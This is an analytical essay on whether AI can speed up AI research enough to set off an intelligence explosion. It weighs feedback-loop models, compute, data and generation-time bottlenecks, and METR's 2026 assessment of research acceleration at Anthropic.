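*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the assumption that only the number of researchers matters. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This seems implausible, as the author says, because a thousand students could run many experiments but might never think of the right one.

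The paper's own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A company that improved only efficiency would have more and more AI researchers, but they couldn't take over the remaining tasks until capability improved too.

Correcting the assumption could raise or lower *r*. If doubling researchers' intelligence helps more than doubling their number, better AI would increase research effort by more than the simple equation allows, and *r* would in effect be higher. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency. In that case, research has produced less useful progress than the estimates suggest, and *r* should be lower. Ho and Whitfill mention both possibilities and say there is little evidence for choosing between them.

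### Estimating the loop from current AI

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem. In their September 2026 calibration, they don't try to work out how many ordinary researchers equal one excellent researcher. They treat the effect of more capable AI on research as something to measure, and calculate how large it would have to be. Progress in AI accelerates without outside help if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

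The return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. Algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments have each been growing about threefold a year, which makes *r* about 1.

Models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues use this to estimate how efficiency affects capability, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. Their figure is 6.5 because they measure efficiency in natural logarithms rather than doublings.

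They had almost no direct evidence about the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated the value it would have to exceed. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, that value is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is the source of their threshold of 15% more research productivity for each point on the index.

When *r* is 1, progress keeps its pace only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, as it does in the simple model of full automation. This explains the threshold, since a doubling of efficiency is worth 4.5 points, and a 15% gain in research effort per point compounds to nearly a doubling over 4.5 points. The calibration measures how close current AI comes to meeting this condition.

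Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point. To gain 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

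The 9% figure is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely inflated. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would work out to only about 4% per point. AI research also depends on computing power as well as people's work. If staff account for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, making the staff four times as productive raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

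The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range widely. The table shows the threshold for four of those estimates, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
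| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The lowest rate covers only the first stage of training for the largest models, while the highest includes everything that companies do to improve a model. If the highest is right, a gain of 9% a point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a gain of 3% or 4% would fall short in every row. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, though this conclusion depends as much on doubts about the engineers' answers as on the 15% threshold.

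### Why the effect may be growing, and why it may fade

An average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point changed along the way. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The early models could barely write a coherent paragraph, so modest improvements to them didn't help researchers. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the company presumably finds the work useful.

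The conclusion could change depending on when the engineers' fourfold gain came. If it all came during the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. No published data show how the gain was spread. The calibration is decent evidence that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about how strong it is now.

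The loop could also become strong enough and then weaken again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The spurt would end if AI could improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on, because the rest would become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. It would also end if the algorithms AI was improving approached their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

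*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying AI progress. Such a period need not start at any particular level of AI ability. A company could build an AI system as good as its best researchers without triggering one, or could trigger one before its AI reaches that level.

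Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents run out of research ideas sooner than people do. METR gave agents the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, a problem on which human volunteers compete. The agents found the first improvements cheaply. But after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run, their progress almost stopped, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The curve for the agents comes from a single run on one problem, and better models may get further. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a million copies of a current model would contribute nearly as much as a million researchers.

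### Feedback between sectors

The loop described so far contains only AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) models a whole economy in which progress in one sector helps research in others. Software and hardware reinforce each other, as in Forethought's account, and greater output also pays for more research and computing power. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none could alone.

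Automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to bring on explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to this as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because ideas in hardware have been getting harder to find relatively slowly.

In the simulation that attracted the most attention, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and output reaches infinity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, explains what this result assumes.

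The model's main assumption is that plenty of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that AI does 20% of the tasks in an economy and people do the rest. Under this assumption, a thousand times as many AI workers would multiply output by about four (1,000^0.2), and adding more would raise it further without limit. If every product instead needed all the tasks in fixed proportions, no number of AI workers could raise output by more than a quarter, because people would still have to do the other 80%.

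Experience gives some reason to prefer the second description. Machines long ago took over most farm work, which was far more than 13% of all work, and growth didn't explode. People moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, and those jobs limited how fast the economy could grow. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but the simulation leaves them out. Chan and colleagues cite their finding that fast enough automation could still produce an explosion, but this replaces a surprising claim about 13% of tasks with a condition about the speed of automation, and nobody has yet shown that AI will meet that condition.

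Passing the threshold doesn't mean an explosion is close, either. If the loops are only just strong enough, output could take many decades to reach infinity, as in the 36-year example above. The six-year figure comes from assuming that software research is completely automated at the outset, so it is not a forecast of when that will happen. Davidson and colleagues describe their result as a statement about what is possible.

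### Why the two papers give different answers

These two papers don't contradict each other, though one finds that AI feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration and the other finds that it could produce infinite growth in six years. Basil Halperin co-wrote both, and Cunningham and colleagues use the other paper's mathematics in the part of their paper on the wider economy.

Much of the difference comes from the papers' starting points. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports to estimate how much AI was helping with research by 2026, when people still did a large part of it. The simulation starts from a future in which people do none of the software research. If companies reach that point, capability should have a much larger effect on research effort, and the 9% figure will no longer apply.

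The calibration also holds computing power and data fixed, while the simulation lets the economy reinvest what it earns. This difference matters because the strengths of separate feedback loops add up. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the software loop has a strength of a little under 0.6, and self-sustaining acceleration requires a total of 1. If AI earned enough money to buy more chips and data, and these supplied the rest, progress could accelerate without any improvement in AI's ability to do research. Since the number of chips can multiply during an intelligence explosion, a forecaster should count this loop too.

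Nobody knows how strong it is. Estimating it would require five more quantities, including how much a more capable AI adds to economic output, for which there is little evidence. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. By contrast, the revenue of the leading AI companies has been roughly tripling each year.

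If an intelligence explosion begins inside a few companies, their budgets matter more than national output. So far, most of their money has come from investors who expect AI to become far more valuable, rather than from customers. This money lets the companies buy chips now, which strengthens the loop, but the loop could weaken quickly if investors lost confidence.

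## Whether compute, data or slow steps stop the loop

A company that automated all its researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, data to train models on and time to train them. Estimates of *r* mostly leave out these needs, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves out the compute used for experiments. The loop could therefore stall even if the estimated *r* is high enough to sustain it.

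### Cooks and ovens

In AI research, researchers and the compute for experiments are like the cooks and the oven in a bakery. If a bakery with one oven hires ten times as many cooks and the extra cooks can make sandwiches, it sells far more food, and economists would call cooks and ovens substitutes. If the bakery sells only bread, the cooks have to wait for the oven, and the two are complements.

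The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. The table shows how much research effort grows if a company gets many more researchers but no more compute, assuming labour and compute matter equally at the start.

| σ | With 100 times the researchers | With a million times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
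| 0.9 | 7 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | None |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. But the ceiling can be very high, so showing that labour and compute are complements isn't enough to rule out a large acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects whether a loop that runs on software alone becomes explosive. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that *r* must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, *r* must be above 3. If σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But then a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

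### One set of data, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when this happens, and the size of the increase shows how easily compute replaces labour. For every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This puts σ at 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

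But AI models also grew much larger, and researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore did a second calculation, which counts the near-full-size experiments that research compute can run instead of the compute itself. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This calculation gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of experiments also grows.

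The same puzzle could arise at the bakery. If it buys more oven space as ovens get cheaper, it seems to be replacing cooks with ovens. But if its cakes have grown so large that each one fills an oven, it is buying the space because it needs it to bake them.

The data are too poor to show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method depends on changes over time. If the true ratio changed, both answers could be wrong, especially the second, which assumes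 that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed.

The first answer is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. The second stayed near or below zero in every check. The very large effect of accounting for model size is another reason to lean towards complements, since it should have made no difference if only the amount of compute mattered. I put only a little weight on this, because wages, models and computing budgets all grew together, and their effects are hard to separate with 27 observations.

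AI companies could get much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measuring their progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers would need less compute. These researchers could test ideas on small models and predict the results at full size. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Better researchers could also choose and design their experiments more carefully, and write code that leaves chips idle less often.

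All of these would help, but a one-off improvement would only raise the limit on progress, not remove it. If AI learned to run experiments a thousand times smaller and then improved no further, research effort would grow until compute for experiments ran short again. More efficient algorithms might not reduce the compute each experiment needs, because a company that uses them to train a more capable model will want to test its next ideas on a model of similar capability. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. A much higher limit might still be enough for an intelligence explosion, since AI could surpass people at most tasks before reaching it.

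Companies can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. That growth could slow if companies run short of electricity or money, or if the public objects. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Improvements that need scale

Small experiments are useful only if an idea that works on a small model works about as well on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that how well the most important improvements in language models worked depended on the model's size.

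Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one by one and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements gave only 7.9 because they overlapped. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements the team didn't test, the total at small scale was under 100.

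Most of the missing progress came from two changes that help more as models get larger. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM in a comparison at low compute and 29 times as efficient at higher compute. Extending the trend to 2023 compute levels gives a factor of 352. The other was training models on more data relative to their size, which gives a further factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

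Growth in compute can therefore look like progress in algorithms. If a company trains larger and larger models with the same modern algorithms, their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with size, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), far fewer than commercial models have, and extending the measured trend to their size would magnify any small error in it. The study also stops in 2023, before most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. But the basic finding, that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

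The finding weakens the case for an explosion on a fixed number of chips. Using somewhat different figures from the same research, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that at a fixed level of compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and that most of this slower progress came from the transformer. The finding also undermines the reply about small experiments, because a million AI researchers with few chips might overlook the next transformer if it looked like one modest improvement among many on a small model.

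Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model of algorithmic progress is wrong, but they suggest another explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to large models because their employers kept buying more compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, these researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Forethought suggests that each large increase in compute may also make new kinds of improvement possible, so an explosion that began with many more chips than companies have now might lead to more improvements than we would expect from past progress.

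Both suggestions are untested, because no leading AI company has had to work for years with a fixed supply of chips. They are good reasons not to treat the 13-month figure as a limit on how fast progress can go. But they don't justify forecasts that assume progress would continue at its past rate if compute stopped growing, since most of that progress came while compute was growing rapidly.

### Better data

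Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include gains from cleaner training text as well as from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that few recent algorithmic changes had a large effect and that better data mattered far more than most of them.

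Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public set of training methods and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while the same switch in methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection came from a far larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

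The result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has too little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one can absorb a lot of it. New training methods also make very large training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture. Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning, although they think it produced many of the gains of the past two years.

If much of the progress came from better data, the loop could run short of data. AI researchers can keep rewriting a training program, but people write far less new text each year than the internet already holds, and filtering the existing text can only help so much. Patel and Han relay a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says automated researchers would be well suited to filtering, since they could train models on different selections of text and see which did best. Filtering would then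 improve faster, but it would also reach its limit sooner.

Companies would need other sources of new data. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design the practice tasks that companies use in reinforcement learning. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. It is harder for treatment plans or business strategies, because someone has to wait to learn whether they worked. A data shortage is therefore more likely to make progress uneven across fields than to stop it everywhere.

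### How long each trip round the loop takes

Even with plenty of chips and data, a company needs time to build each new model. Equations like Jones's leave out this time, because in them every improvement speeds up research the moment it exists. Ord argues that leaving it out makes infinite growth look much easier to reach than it is.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If the growth is continuous, capability reaches infinity after exactly one year. If a company instead releases one new model a year, and each adds the square of its predecessor's capability, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million after five years. Capability still grows very fast, but it never reaches infinity, because the company has built only a finite number of models by any date and each adds a finite amount.

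Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks. In Solomonoff's example, AI systems design their own chips, and the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. These times add up to four years, so an infinite number of generations would fit into four years.

Ord proves a general theorem about loops that work in steps. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

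- The generation times shrink so fast that all of them together add up to a finite length of time.
- The gains from all the generations together have no upper limit.

Whether growth can reach infinity by a finite date depends far more on how quickly the generations shorten than on how much each one improves. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, growth reaches infinity by a finite date even when each adds only a single point of capability. It can't do so at any date, however large each gain is, if the generation time shrinks more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its first length.

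The time between generations of AI can't shrink to zero. Ord notes that AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower loops advance too.

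If each generation of AI brings the same percentage gain but takes some minimum time to develop, progress accelerates until development time falls to that minimum, then continues at a fast but constant exponential rate. Later it levels off as AI approaches another limit, such as the best possible algorithms.

The height of the floor makes a large difference. In the table, every generation doubles efficiency. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before until the time per generation reaches the floor.

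| Shortest possible generation | Gain in efficiency after five years | Final pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| One year (no acceleration) | 32 times | The same |
| Six months | 256 times | 2 times |
| Three months | 2,048 times | 4 times |
| One month | 65,536 times | 12 times |
| No floor | Infinite | No limit |

Any floor on generation time rules out the last row. But a floor of three months, about as long as some leading training runs take, would still leave AI 64 times more efficient after five years than it would have been without acceleration. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers. A forecast for 2050 depends far more on whether the floor is one month or six than on whether growth heads for infinity or stops accelerating at one doubling a month. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation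 times.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

An acceleration could also be confined to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in most of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research, so AI might improve fast at coding, optimisation and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the result, but slowly at nursing or management. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything.

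People could easily mistake a narrow acceleration for a general one. If an AI system goes from 99% to 100% accuracy on some set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though it has only stopped making the last few mistakes. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure. An infinite time horizon would mean that AI could complete tasks like those in METR's test perfectly, however long they were, but the same system might still be worse than a person at learning a new job.

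Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. An AI system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm would be useful in hospitals as well as laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as possible but don't estimate how likely it is.

The same unevenness exists within AI research, and they think it will probably cause growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model. If AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of a thousand but can't improve the other, the total falls by just under half. Efficiency almost doubles and then stops improving, unless AI learns to speed up the other process too, which would start another spurt.

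Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help least with new network designs, which take many resources to test. Gundlach and colleagues found that such designs mattered most, so AI could at first bring dramatic gains without speeding up the kind of work that drove most of the earlier progress.

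### What people outside the companies would see

Each outcome would leave different signs:

| Outcome | Likely signs |
|---|---|
| Too little compute | Companies automate most of their research, but progress speeds up only when new data centres open |
| Too little data | AI improves quickly where it can check its own work, and companies pay more for expert knowledge and private records |
| A floor on generation time | New models arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, which then settle at a steady length |
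| A growth spurt | Scores rise unusually fast for some months, then return to their old pace even though AI does more of the research |
| A narrow acceleration | AI solves famous problems in mathematics and writes excellent software, but most other work changes slowly |
| A broad acceleration | Scores on unrelated tests speed up together, including tests of work that is hard to check, and companies a few months behind the leader fall much further behind |

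In its first few months, a growth spurt could look like the start of a broad acceleration. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can show for certain whether growth will become explosive. If capability grew by 10%, 20% and then 30% in three successive months, progress would be accelerating, but AI might still reach a limit the following month. The most useful early evidence would come from inside the companies, which know how long each generation takes and which parts of the research AI has sped up.

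## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Until recently, nearly everything outsiders knew about how much AI speeds up AI research came from the AI companies. The best independent evidence is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

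METR's findings are good evidence that AI speeds up research, weaker evidence that the speed-up is growing, and hardly any evidence that it sustains itself without more chips or staff. AI could be speeding up research without the speed-up growing, and even a growing speed-up might depend on adding chips or staff.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio wrote that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, but METR took no payment. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse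 data.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered models the public has never seen, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests.

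Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders still have to take METR's central conclusion largely on trust.

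There were smaller problems too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

It isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But it had also promised stronger security by the time AI doubled its pace of research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly asking the industry to slow down.

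### Twice as fast, on tests

METR's public report centres on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores had been rising at a fairly steady rate, but in October 2025 they began rising about 1.9 times as fast.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in its analysis. Overall, METR judges that the pace is about double what it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

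When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier figures were too low, that error explains part of the apparent acceleration.

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one large jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone looking only at released models could argue this, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

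But all of these scores come from well-specified tasks. Progress on such tasks can accelerate even if people do all the research, because a company may find a better way to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress across the industry had accelerated on three of four measures. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way and companies have deliberately trained their models to do better. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure.

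METR acknowledges that the index might overstate real improvement for this reason, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also says the true acceleration could be higher, for reasons such as AI soon taking over more of the research.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power did grow throughout, and that growth contributed to progress.

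METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could each have started it, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't account for how long the faster pace has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration. It calls that figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

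The 80% is easy to misread because it is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's extra help would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI then raised it from 1.2 to 2, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's range.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI's extra help | Speed-up from AI |
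|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

Before October 2025, AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers a little, so its total benefit compared with having no AI is somewhat larger than the figures in the last column.

METR saw no evidence that shortages of data, compute or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against an early stall, but METR isn't confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A year is also a short period for a forecast to 2050. And because Anthropic expects to keep getting more chips, the finding doesn't show what would happen to a company limited to the chips it already had.

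AI mostly helped people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life". METR's doubling therefore measures people working with very good assistants. An intelligence explosion would need AI to do the research itself, and nobody has measured how fast that research would go.

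### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's own figures show larger gains. By its count, the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code as engineers did before AI agents. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast less than a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that nobody has audited these figures, and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

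In September 2026 Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate the share. Even if the work Claude led had taken up 26% of the staff's time and now took none, they could do only about 35% more of everything else, well short of twice as much.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning.

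These figures are good evidence that AI does a lot of work at both companies. But a research group can produce far more code, experiments and reports without learning things much faster.

### From lines of code to research progress

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much research an eightfold rise in code represents. He stresses that the conclusions are his own and that some colleagues disagree.

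He assumes that researchers spent about half their time on code before they had AI, and the rest on work such as planning experiments and discussing results. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output then rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output.

This answer changes little if code is harder to substitute for other work. Researchers would then have moved much of their time from coding to other useful work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made them far more than eight times as fast at coding. Their total output would still have risen by about 2.75 times.

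But AI-written code may not be equivalent to the code people used to write. Programmers in an early-2025 METR trial wrote more lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many, based on only ten people. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much useful code, which implies that each researcher gets about twice as much done.

Researchers also need compute. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table uses this formula to convert both estimates into research speed, with compute unchanged.

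| | Taking the code at face value | If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

The last row is close to METR's estimate, which used a different method based on test scores. The agreement is modestly reassuring, but many pairs of rough estimates between 1 and 3 would be just as close, and the exponents in Greenblatt's formula are guesses.

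Kwa thinks the true gain per researcher could be higher than his estimate of 2.8 times, because he assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the gain would be 3.2 times. The gain could also be lower, because people are tempted to write code they don't need when AI makes it easy. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. A reader who replied to Kwa described the same problem in product development, where people can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

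Results on individual tasks can mislead in a similar way. Code that now runs 52 times as fast may have been easy to improve, while a company's real training code has usually had many engineers working on it already. A project speeds up far less than the task does unless that task takes up most of the project's time. Anthropic considers the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

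### What staff believe about their own speed

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered without much effort and faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast.

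Greenblatt's formula makes the figure of 12 implausible. If all of Anthropic's researchers did 12 times as much useful work, the company's research would go about four times as fast even with no extra compute, which is above the highest figure METR considered likely. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or extra labour adds much less to research than the formula assumes.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised the same doubt about the earlier fourfold figure. Taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work, including meetings, thinking and writing, into each hour. Redwood considered that very unlikely. People who say "four times" may instead be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or counting work they would never have done without it.

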